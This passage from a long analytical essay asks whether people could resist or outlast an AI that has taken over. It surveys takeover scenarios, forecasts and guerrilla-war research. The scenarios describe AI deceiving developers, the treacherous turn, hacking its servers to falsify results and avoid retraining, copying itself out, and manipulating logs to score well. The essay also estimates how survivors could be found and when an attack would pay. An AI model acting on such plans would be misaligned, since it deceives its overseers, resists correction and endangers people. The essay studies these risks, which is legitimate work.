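If a ruler that depended on human workers killed them, it would soon lose its power stations, and probably its computers too. This dependence protects people for as long as it lasts. A self-sufficient ruler might have everything on the list except the objective.

### A ruler with no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected that the RAND team had set the wrong test. The Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) argues that conquerors seldom need to kill many of their subjects. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The essay also argues that an AI that has taken control can cause extinction by any means and over any timespan. A comment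 below the essay adds that the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

Rotterdam is a slightly misleading example, because the Dutch army had already been fighting for four days and was losing. But the argument about time is sound, and it weakens the RAND team's main reason for optimism, which is that scattered communities are hard to reach. A ruler that nobody can remove has time to reach them one by one.

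Suppose people hide in 20 separate refuges, and the ruler has a 2 percent chance each year of finding any particular one. After a century, the chance that at least one refuge is still undiscovered is

1 − (1 − 0.98^100)^20, or about 94 percent.

After two centuries it is about 30 percent, and after five it is less than a tenth of 1 percent. To survive indefinitely, people in the refuges would have to set up new ones faster than the ruler found the old ones. They would have to travel to do this, and travellers are easier to spot than people who stay underground.

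The ruler may also not want to look for survivors. The Observatory shows that a ruler could take as long as it liked to find them, but this matters only if it wants everybody dead or sees some use in killing the last few.

### Death as a side effect

Survivors could die even if the ruler had no interest in them. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* compares a superintelligence in uncontested control to a technological civilization whose industry could double much faster than ours. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius and a pandemic slows as immunity spreads, but this growth would continue until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. The ruler might cover the land with factories and power plants, raise the surface temperature with their waste heat, or take the planet apart for materials. People on a remote island would then die as a side effect, like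 animals in a valley that engineers flood for a reservoir.

Waste heat gives a rough idea of the timing. People use about 20 terawatts of energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled six times, to 1,280 terawatts, the extra heat would be about 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, comparable to the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added so far. After 12 doublings it would be

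20 × 2^12 = about 82,000 terawatts,

or two-thirds of absorbed sunlight, and no refuge on the surface would be habitable. At the pace of the last half-century, 12 doublings would take more than 400 years. If the ruler's industry doubled every year, they would take 12. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat than this, because they mostly collect sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway.

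The argument holds only if the ruler keeps expanding on Earth. Gregory Stock argues that machines may do better in the cold vacuum of space. A ruler could build most of its industry there. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's output, so a ruler could leave the planet its normal daylight and still capture almost all of the sun's energy. A ruler that cared very slightly about people might do so, but one that didn't care at all would have no reason to give up even that much.

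AISafety.info acknowledges that its conclusion depends on assumptions. People might survive if somebody stopped the takeover partway, or if the superintelligence cared a little about them, perhaps because of a deal. Otherwise, a refuge protects people only until the superintelligence's industry reaches it.

### What forecasters expected

The best-known attempt to estimate the odds of human survival is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts. They discussed the risks in teams and wrote out their reasons. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

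| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction is a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is less than a fifth of theirs. Dividing one median by another is crude, but these ratios suggest that both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave more than 5,000 people alive.

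Their most common reason was that killing nearly everyone would be extremely difficult. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that perhaps 10,000 people belong to uncontacted tribes that need nothing from the rest of the world. Another team compared such people to raccoons. Because raccoons would pose little or no threat to an AI, the team didn't expect it to exterminate them.

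These forecasts also cover whether anyone builds a sufficiently advanced AI and whether it turns on people, so they don't give people's chances after a takeover. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk assuming that by 2070 AI could replace all human labor or transform the economy as much as that would. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2 to 6 percent among the experts.

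Three years later, the organisers checked the questions whose answers had become known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July of that year. But accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks, so it doesn't show whose extinction forecast to trust.

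In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and worried experts were much closer to agreement in their longer-term forecasts, though these covered a wider range of harms. They were roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe this century. Over the next thousand years, they gave medians of 30 and 40 percent, respectively, that AI would severely harm humanity through a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. The longer forecast is more relevant if the AI in control has no deadline.

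### Places to hide

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* expects people in bunkers or on remote islands to survive a nuclear war, but suggests that forecasters may have rated AI the greater danger because it can deliberately hunt survivors. Bunkers protect people from blast, radiation and infection, but are much less useful against an attacker that is looking for them.

Governments keep records of their large shelters, and a ruler that had captured the governments would have those records. It could find other shelters by their air vents and heat. A person gives off about 100 watts of heat, so 500 people would give off 50 kilowatts from their bodies alone. They would also need roughly 600 tonnes of dry food to last five years. The ruler could block the vents or wait outside until the food ran out, without having to fight its way in.

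Nuclear submarines are harder to find, and they make their own air and fresh water. But they usually carry only about three months of food, and the ruler would control the ports. A crew could fish or land on an empty coast, but it would then be living in the open with a boat that is easy to spot.

People can live off remote land indefinitely, but farming it makes them visible. A village of 150 that grew all its own food might need most of a square kilometre of fields. Commercial satellites already photograph nearly all of the Earth's land every day, in enough detail to show a new clearing that size. Hunter-gatherers leave fewer traces, but they often need several square kilometres per person and can't manufacture ammunition or radio parts.

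A million drones, each searching one square kilometre an hour, could cover the Earth's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land in a little over six days. Recharging, bad weather and forest would stretch that to months, and caves or dense jungle would still hide some people. The ruler could repeat the search every year with better sensors.

People in remote places are therefore safer if the ruler has no reason to harm them than if they rely on not being found. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, drive visitors away with bows and arrows. The Indian government knows where they are and could quickly land troops, but it has chosen to leave them alone and keep others away.

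This sort of safety makes it hard to act against the AI or rebuild later. AISafety.info notes that an AI might ignore remote populations only as long as they didn't start rebuilding human civilization. Rebuilding would also be slow, since a group of 5,000 growing by 1 percent a year would need more than 500 years to reach a million, and the AI could watch its fields spread. The RAND team adds that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

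Hidden survivors might still get an opportunity if the ruler broke down or split into warring factions. They could not control whether that happened, but they could improve their chances of using the opportunity by keeping books, seeds and tools, and by teaching their children what had happened.

### Why weaker sides sometimes win

Some of the people out of reach might prefer to fight. Guerrillas avoid large battles, attack where the enemy is weak, and disappear into rough terrain or among civilians. Small, poorly armed movements have used these tactics to drive out some of the most powerful armies in history.

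The political scientist Andrew Mack, in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), explained this by unequal political will. The weaker side is fighting to survive, while the stronger side faces no direct threat to its existence, so the war has to compete with everything else it wants to do with its money and soldiers. If it can't win quickly, its losses and spending mount and its own people start to disagree about whether to go on. By 1960 the French army had broken up most of the guerrilla units inside Algeria, but the guerrillas held out while the war divided France, and the French government accepted Algerian independence in 1962.

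Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, argues that the choice of strategy matters more. He begins with the 1974 boxing match between Muhammad Ali and George Foreman, who were equally motivated to win. Foreman hit harder, but Ali leaned on the ropes, let Foreman punch until he was exhausted, and knocked him out in the eighth round.

Arreguín-Toft tested the idea on wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side had at least ten times the other's material power, measured by population and armed forces. The stronger side won 88 percent of the wars between 1800 and 1849 but fewer than half of those between 1950 and 1998. He divided strategies into *direct* ones, which attack the enemy's armed forces, and *indirect* ones, which attack its will to fight. The main indirect strategy is guerrilla war for the weaker side and, for the stronger side, what he calls "barbarism", deliberate harm to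 civilians and prisoners.

| Strategies | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|
| Both direct or both indirect | 76% | 24% |
| One direct, one indirect | 37% | 63% |

A conventional army that chases guerrillas spends months seeking a battle that they avoid. In Mack's account, delay also turns the public against the war, so the two explanations are more compatible than their authors' disagreement suggests.

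The data show that a tenfold advantage in numbers often isn't enough. They are weaker evidence of how much strategy contributed, because researchers classified each side's methods after the war, and the weaker sides may have chosen guerrilla war where the terrain already favoured them. A war's outcome can also change after researchers have recorded it. Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book of the same name contrasts the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan with an American victory there within months, but the Taliban took the country back in 2021, after 20 years of fighting.

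### An opponent with nowhere else to go

War-weariness would affect an AI ruler differently. It wouldn't grow frightened or homesick, and its machines have no families to press politicians to end the war. It would still have other uses for its resources, which is an important part of Mack's explanation. For example, drones searching a mountain range couldn't help build a power station at the same time. But a long war usually becomes harder for human armies to bear each year, while improving factories would make it less of a drain on an AI ruler's resources.

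The same ruler would face no elections or hostile newspapers. If there were several AIs and some thought the war was a waste, their quarrels could roughly substitute for domestic opposition. Human collaborators might also object, and a ruler that depended on their work would have to take notice, as it would of a strike or a large nonviolent campaign. A self-sufficient AI with a single set of goals would have no domestic opposition.

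Reluctance to kill civilians has protected many guerrillas, who depend on villagers for food, recruits and warnings. To cut off this support in Malaya, the British moved about half a million people into guarded settlements in the 1950s, which was one of the milder cases of forced resettlement. An indifferent AI could empty a whole province or kill everyone in it. Arreguín-Toft calls such attacks on civilians barbarism and classes both barbarism and guerrilla war as indirect strategies. He found that weaker sides won only 24 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same type of strategy.

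A brutal occupier can still lose. Soviet forces killed hundreds of thousands of Afghan civilians but eventually withdrew. The Afghan guerrillas could rest and train at bases in Pakistan, and they got weapons from the United States and other countries. Vietnamese guerrillas likewise relied on Soviet and Chinese arms and on routes through Laos and Cambodia. Even the Dutch, whose surrender the Observatory uses as its example, had a government in exile in London, and Allied armies liberated them in 1945. People under a world ruler would have no friendly country to supply them, though they might if the takeover was still incomplete or rival AIs divided the planet.

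The most damaging difference is probably that an AI ruling the Earth would have nowhere to withdraw to, unless it had moved most of its industry into space. France could leave Algeria and still survive as a country, and the Soviet Union could pull its army out of Afghanistan. Guerrillas do much worse against governments that are fighting for their own existence on their own territory. Sri Lanka's army, for example, destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009. Guerrillas can also win without capturing the enemy's capital, but people who wanted to remove the AI would eventually have to reach its computers and destroy every copy of it, which would be difficult.

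Strategy offers less hope than the 63 percent suggests, because the weaker side gains most when the stronger one chooses the wrong approach. Human armies have often kept fighting the way they were trained to, but a superintelligence could change a failing approach within days. It could also watch far more of the country than any army Arreguín-Toft studied, though people can make the search harder by scattering and using rough terrain.

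### Too much trouble to finish

The best remaining possibility is that the last rebels cost more to hunt down than they are worth. The ruler compares a single expense now with a small loss every year. Let guerrillas do damage worth 3 a year, and suppose that eliminating them would cost 40. If next year's damage counts for 90 percent as much as this year's, all the damage they will ever do is worth

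3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30,

and the ruler leaves them alone. If next year's damage counts for 95 percent, the total is 60 and the ruler finishes the war. A patient AI would therefore tolerate less than an impatient one. Even the impatient ruler would attack once better machines had brought the cost of hunting them below 30.

Under these conditions, guerrillas are safest when they do very little damage, but then they win nothing beyond survival. If they do more, the ruler has a reason either to destroy them or to offer concessions if they stop. Suppose the ruler would lose 60 from their attacks and 40 from hunting them down. It should then be willing to concede anything worth less than 40 to it, provided it believes they will keep the peace.

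Communities of escaped slaves in Jamaica, known as Maroons, once obtained terms of this kind. They held the island's mountains and raided plantations for decades. British troops didn't know the country and died in large numbers of tropical diseases, which would not affect a machine. In 1739 the colonial government signed a treaty that gave the western Maroons land, freedom and self-government. In return they had to hand over future runaways and help put down slave revolts.

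The treaty lasted 56 years for Trelawny Town, the largest Maroon settlement. War broke out there in 1795, and the British brought in tracking dogs from Cuba. The Maroons surrendered on a promise that they could stay on the island, but the governor deported more than 500 of them to Nova Scotia. Accompong, another town under the same treaty, had sided with the colony, and its people still live on their land.

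## How takeover scenarios treat human resistance

The best-known accounts of how an AI might take over include few strikes, bargains or guerrilla wars. They are mainly about how people could lose control, so they end when that happens or cover the aftermath in a paragraph. Five questions make the accounts easier to compare: what the AI controls, when people notice, what they try, what defeats them, and which assumption the outcome depends on.

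### Attack without warning

Bostrom set the pattern in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, researchers improve an AI until it is better at AI design than they are. It then improves itself until it also excels at strategy, persuasion, hacking and inventing technology. In the next phase, which he calls covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan and hides it. If its makers have cut it off from the internet, it talks them into connecting it or hacks its way out, then gathers money and computers.

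The open phase starts once the AI no longer needs secrecy. It might begin with a strike that kills everyone and destroys any other machine that could oppose the AI. Bostrom suggests weapons that copy themselves, because the AI would have to hide only a microscopic stock beforehand. If the AI was sure that people couldn't interfere, it might not attack them, and they would die when its construction projects ruined their habitat. He warns readers not to take the details too seriously, since a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan.

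In this scenario, people don't resist because they don't learn about the takeover until the AI kills them. This follows from what Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise shut it down, and attacks only when it expects to win. An AI that can choose when to attack will wait until resistance is hopeless, so people have a real chance to fight back only if it miscalculates or something forces it to act early.

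Suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance of winning if it attacks today and a 95 percent chance if it attacks next year. If there is a 10 percent chance that its developers replace it during the year, waiting gives it a 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, chance of winning, so it waits. If the chance of replacement is 20 percent, waiting gives it only 76 percent, so it should attack now, which leaves people a one-in-five chance of beating it. An AI that attacks early may also still need human workers, as Cotra expects.

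In his 2014 scenario, Bostrom imagined one project pulling far ahead of the rest of the world, but several companies now release models of similar ability within months of each other. He also suggested that an AI might hide what it is doing, which looks more realistic now than it did then. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing manipulated logs to get a good score, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

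Yudkowsky and Soares tell a newer version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained the title to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. He said the most likely result of building an AI better than the best human at every mental task is "literally everybody on the planet dying".

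In the book's story, an AI called Sable hides its thinking from the company that trained it, steals a copy of itself, and acquires money and human helpers. It still depends on people, so it spreads an engineered virus that causes cancer. Governments turn to AI for treatments and to robots to do the work of the sick and dead. People make a tremendous effort, but they direct it at the disease, and their work gives Sable the computers and factories it needs to eventually do without them.

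### A warning that people ignore

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has two endings. In the "race" ending, a whistleblower warns the public in October 2027 by leaking a memo suggesting that the leading American company's newest AI is misaligned. The public is furious, but a committee of company executives and government officials votes six to four to keep using the AI because China is only months behind.

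The AI then designs a successor that is loyal to it. The successor gives excellent advice, manages job losses so well that most people don't mind, and gets robot factories from a government that wants to keep up with China. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty and jointly design a new AI to enforce it, much as Colossus merged with Guardian. In 2030 the new AI releases diseases that spread unnoticed, then triggers them, killing most of humanity within hours. Drones hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

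This AI secretly rules for about two years while people are still building its robots. They could hurt it during that time by refusing to work, but they see no reason to because they think it works for them. The ending assumes that leaders would keep racing after a serious warning and that nobody would find better evidence before the factories were finished.

The only successful uprising in *AI 2027* comes in its other ending, in which the developers slow down and build an obedient AI. In 2030, Chinese protesters bring down their government with help from drones and from the government's own superintelligence, which sabotages the crackdown.

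### Takeovers that need human helpers

Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked with Bostrom, gave a more practical account in a two-part podcast interview in June 2023. It predates today's AI agents, but it focuses more than most on how an AI would get from computers to physical power.

In Shulman's scenario, AIs already do much of the work at the company that makes them. They begin by hacking the servers they run on, so they can show their developers false results and avoid retraining. This gives them control of computers but not of territory. They might then design biological weapons and threaten to use them, while promising wealth and safety to governments or factions that help. The helpers would supply labour and soldiers until the AIs had enough robots, much as local allies supplied most of Cortés's army.

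People play a larger part in this scenario than in the others. Once the AIs make threats and offers, some governments know about them and can refuse, search for the machines or prepare for war. The AIs need only some governments to accept. If each of 200 governments had an independent 2 percent chance of agreeing to help, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 percent. But a small, poor country couldn't build a robot army. If only ten countries had enough industry, the AIs' chance of finding a useful partner would fall to about 18 percent. The outcome therefore depends largely on how large a partner the AIs need and how much their threats frighten everyone else.

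Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) follows an AI called U3 from its training to the near-destruction of humanity. Clymer is a technical AI safety researcher at the nonprofit laboratory Redwood Research. *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, a podcast reading of the story by The Cognitive Revolution, describes it as grounded in current industry trends. U3 conceals its goals from its developers and spreads its influence through other computers. A war between the United States and China and a release of engineered organisms then leave people too weak to stop it.

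A small population survives in enclosed settlements that the AI, U3, provides. Nobody there is free enough to threaten U3, so their survival does not count as meaningful resistance. The story depends on U3 setting its human opponents against each other before any of them recognise it as the enemy.

### Losing control without a takeover day

In 2019 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a short essay called *What failure looks like*. It describes two kinds of failure, neither of which requires a secret weapon.

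In the slower scenario, AI gets very good at improving whatever people can measure. A company can easily measure how satisfied its customers say they are, and a police force can easily count reported crimes, but it is harder to measure whether customers are better off or streets are safer. AI systems therefore improve the reported numbers in ways that drift away from what people wanted. Laws and supervisors correct some of this, but they too rely on measurements and reports that AI systems can influence. Countries that slow down AI fall behind. Meanwhile, many people are getting richer, and well-informed people honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong.

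In the faster scenario, some AI systems have learned to seek influence, and they behave well as long as that helps them get it. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster then causes a few of them to misbehave, which disrupts others, until so much has failed at once that people can't recover. People notice at this point, but they no longer know how to run their society without the failing machines.

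*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, extends the slower story to the economy, culture and government. The paper argues that these institutions have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences. In its scenario, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies, and AI produces more of what people read and watch. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Elections may continue, but a government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to respect the results, and an automated police force makes an uprising much less likely to succeed.

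People could lose power gradually without any AI planning it or anyone announcing a new ruler. If their bargaining power fell by 10 percent a year, they would have about 12 percent of it left after 20 years (0.9^20). The best time to strike would be at the beginning, when they had lost the least, but that is also when they would find it hardest to persuade each other that a strike was necessary.

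However, most of the decline in human influence would happen in public. Voters could follow the employment figures and tax AI companies while they could still control the government through elections. If at least some AI systems remained honest and obedient, people could also ask them whether humans were losing control and what to do about it. The argument in Kulveit et al.'s "Gradual Disempowerment" holds only if competition between companies and countries is strong enough to prevent such corrections, which is possible but hardly certain over several decades.

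### The scenarios side by side

| Scenario | What the AI controls | When people notice | What they try | What defeats them | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Secret computers and weapons | When it attacks | Nothing | Weapons already in place | It can prepare alone and unseen |
| Christiano, 2019 | Systems that society runs on | Slowly, or during a collapse | Rules, inspections, slowing down | Competition and dependence | People can't check or replace the systems |
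| Shulman, 2023 | Its own servers, then weapons and helpers | When it threatens or recruits | Refusal or war, if they can unite | Threats, collaborators and robots | Enough useful people will help it |
| *AI 2027*, race ending, 2025 | Advice to governments, then industry | A leak in 2027, then the attack in 2030 | Protest and a committee vote | Trust, then disease | Leaders race on after a warning |
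| Clymer, 2025 | Company systems and hacked computers | Too late to respond | Fighting one another | War and disease | It can divide people before they identify it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | A stolen copy, money and helpers | Probably never in time | Curing the disease | Technology that people helped it build | It can hide while still weak |
| Kulveit and co-authors, 2025 | No single AI is in control | Gradually, if at all | Politics and regulation | Loss of economic value | Competition prevents correction |

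In four of the seven scenarios, deception keeps people from recognising an enemy, and a weapon or disease kills large numbers of them before they can organise. Growing wealth keeps many people content in *AI 2027* and in the slower half of Christiano's essay. None of the seven describes an open revolt in detail, such as how rebels would communicate, how long the AI would need human workers, or what the rebels could damage that the AI couldn't replace. Shulman comes closest because his AIs must deal with people who know about them.

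The seven scenarios are weak evidence that revolts would fail. All of them come from people worried about AI, and a writer who wants to show that the danger is real has little reason to describe the rebels' best plan. The scenarios also share ideas, so they aren't independent forecasts. Kokotajlo and Clymer, for example, were writing for readers who already knew Bostrom's ideas.

Takeover scenarios offer a good reason to expect few open revolts. An AI that can deceive people, keep them comfortable or wait does not need to fight them openly. But some AIs may be unable to wait, and the scenarios give the least detail about the period that might follow an early attack, when the AI would be in control but still need millions of workers.

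### Four checkpoints after superintelligence

Some critics think people would have several later opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. The philosophers Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk and five colleagues collected this reasoning from newspapers and magazines and set it out as a formal argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument":

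1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. People would have an opportunity to intervene at each one.
3. So people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

The earliest checkpoint is whether to build a superintelligence at all. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues find this checkpoint the most promising, but doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in time or agree to stop. They note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter requested in 2023.

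The other four checkpoints come after somebody has built the superintelligence, which makes them more relevant to resistance.

Blake Richards and three colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, and would therefore want to preserve us, as we preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. Swoboda and colleagues answer that it could get resources without our help, for example by making money on financial markets or manipulating public opinion.

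This is their least convincing reply. Money and persuasion help an AI get human labour, but they don't end its need for that labour. An AI that makes a billion dollars can pay an electricity bill, but people still run the power station. Richards's comparison is also less reassuring than it seems, because farmers preserve millions of plants and still cut them down.

Richards and his co-authors think a superintelligence could take over only if the economy were fully automated, and that people would have many chances to stop before then. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could manipulate the existing economy. Neither side asks what happens if people automate everything voluntarily. In both *AI 2027* and the story of Sable, people keep automating because they want more robots.

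People could refuse to give an AI access to weapons of mass destruction. Swoboda and colleagues expect a superintelligence to break in, using flaws in military software that nobody else has found. That seems plausible for some systems, though a warhead that a crew must arm by hand is harder to hack than a laboratory that accepts orders by email. After a takeover like the one in Jones's novel, the AI already has access to these weapons.

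**Shutdown.** In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to kill them and start turning off the computers. Swoboda and colleagues answer that the AI would have copied itself elsewhere and become so embedded in power grids, banks and communications that turning it off would do widespread damage. It could also deter people by threatening worse. This reply is much stronger, and Vermeer's doubts about a global shutdown support it. In 2023 Schmidt said that AI posed an existential risk, although he was more worried about people misusing it.

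Four checkpoints are better than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose each gives people a 25 percent chance of stopping the AI. If the chances are independent, the overall chance is 68 percent (1 − 0.75^4). If all four depend on the same thing, such as whether the AI can deceive the people in charge, an AI that gets past one will probably get past the rest, and the overall chance is close to 25 percent.

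Swoboda and colleagues assume that the checkpoints are linked, because they infer from the definition of a superintelligence that it would be good enough at planning, persuasion and hacking to get past each one. The definition doesn't establish that a given computer has a security flaw or that a particular official will give in. Swoboda and colleagues give good reasons not to rely on late intervention, but they don't estimate how often it would fail.

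### A slower contest

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden superintelligence in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain staff. They argue that even if an invention appears suddenly, companies and governments adopt it only as fast as people and institutions can change, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

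They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People are powerful because of their tools, and they can use AI as another tool. A company is unlikely to give an AI control over something important until the AI has worked reliably on less important jobs. During that time, engineers can limit its access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as they already do with other risky systems.

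On this view, a takeover would be a long series of smaller disputes over access and authority, many of which people could win. People would learn something from a failed attempt before the next one. Rendall and colleagues, who take the dangers of superintelligence seriously, acknowledge the related argument that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't do much better than trained people at two skills that bear directly on resistance: forecasting events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. The chatbots in Hackenburg's experiments out-persuaded both elite debaters and charity canvassers. This casts some doubt on the prediction but doesn't refute it, because participants sacrificed very little, only part of a one-pound bonus.

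A more serious problem with the argument about gradual trust is that an AI's power may grow faster than its owners' confidence in it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, took access that nobody had given them. But people found out what had happened within days, and Christiano describes the harm from this and similar incidents as very small. The attack is fair evidence that AI systems will escape some limits, but it doesn't show that people couldn't contain a more capable system.

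These critics mainly argue that people could stop an AI before it gained control. They don't explain how people would remove a superintelligence that already ruled, and they have no reason to, since they don't expect one. A reader could accept everything in *AI as Normal Technology* and still agree with Bostrom about what would happen if a superintelligence did take control.

### Where the disagreement lies

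A series of Twitter polls in 2023 was meant to find the exact step at which people stop believing in a takeover. Respondents had to assume that a superintelligence was loose on the internet, could copy itself, was much faster and smarter than people, and wanted to kill everyone. To avoid objections that the scenario relied on magic, the polls ruled out self-improvement and fundamentally new technology. The superintelligence's simple plan was to make money, hire people, gain power, take control, automate its infrastructure and finally kill everyone.

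Respondents judged each step assuming the earlier ones had worked. Nearly everyone accepted that the AI could make money and hire people. The most disputed step was preventing other superintelligences from existing, which 43.7 percent thought would probably work and 48.6 percent thought would probably fail. Disagreement here is sensible because a rival might fight the AI on equal terms or give people somebody to bargain with.

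About a third of respondents expected people to survive the last step, after the AI had taken control of the world and automated everything it needed. Some may have been thinking of survivors in caves and bunkers, and others may have rejected the premises. When asked about the plan as a whole, 34.1 percent thought the AI would probably succeed and 49.1 percent thought it wouldn't.

Mostly the same 30 percent or so of respondents objected to each of the later steps. They seem to have applied a general view about whether such an AI could beat people, so their answers can't be multiplied together like the probabilities of independent steps. If the plan's ten steps were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of working, the whole plan would have about an 11 percent chance (0.8^10). People who answer polls on Twitter also aren't a representative sample, so the percentages are weak evidence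 of wider public opinion.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for the source of the disagreement in people's longer statements. The researchers used a group of language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which has featured many AI researchers and executives since 2018. For each guest, the models extracted conclusions about AI's risks and the premises behind them, then labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Two human coders checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

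The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The models compared optimistic with pessimistic conclusions in more than 9,000 pairs and found that 82 percent of the pairs were contradictory. They then looked for the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

| Type of root disagreement about existential risk | Average share |
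|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. Facts were nearly 39 percent of the premises in these arguments but only 19 percent of the root disagreements, so the two sides accept many of the same facts but draw different conclusions from them. Koçak and colleagues note that experts who spent months discussing AI risk in an adversarial collaboration also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

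Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks its dangers are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures to each new danger, as they have with other technologies. He predicts that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead for long, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages the way spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy answers that people can recover from an ordinary cyberattack but not from an existential catastrophe. He therefore compares guaranteeing safety to writing the most complex program ever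 made without a single bug, and keeping it bug-free for a century or more.

The AI assistants LeCun proposes might make it much harder for an AI to take over, provided that different companies built them and they didn't share its goals. But after a takeover, the AI in control would be running the assistants, so they could only protect people who still own their computers.

The study covers only what guests on one podcast said aloud, and language models made most of the judgements. It also concerns AI risk in general, so it can't show what the speakers would think about a revolt against an AI in power. But recoverability also matters a great deal to that question. If people can recover from a partial takeover, a clumsy first attempt by an AI would leave them warned and still in control of most of the world, but if they can't, that attempt might be their last chance to resist.

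### An open fight

Christiano introduced his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) as "a little bit on the crazier end". In November 2026, he opened the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He was a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke only for himself. The lecture's text appears in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026).

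One speaker defines a takeover as AI systems with their own goals deciding what happens on Earth. If he, an audience member or Donald Trump wanted to stop them, it would be as futile as he or the audience member trying to stop the US military. This definition largely assumes that resistance fails. It also compares resistance to the efforts of individuals, though organized groups can do better. The Taliban outlasted the US military, but that case is different in that the US military could go home.

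Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He hopes they will go slower and that the true figure is therefore much lower, but he still considers the risk exceptionally high. He stresses that he has no quantitative model and that any such number is a subjective opinion. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview a week later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. According to Infobae, his estimate in September was 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three.

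These figures cover whether a takeover happens, and Christiano has given no separate odds for a revolt afterwards. He came closest before the lectures, in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, where he said there was a real chance that within six to 18 months, people would face AI systems so capable that if the systems chose to "fight openly against humans, it would be very hard for humanity to prevail".

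His first lecture described how AI systems might take over. According to 24 Chasa's *Експерт от OpenAI*, a Bulgarian news report based on the Daily Mail's coverage, they would take control of one company, spread across the internet, take over other organisations and win people to their side. Unlike Bostrom's AI, these systems don't have to finish their preparations before anybody notices. Each success gives them more resources for the next, as it did for the conquistadors.

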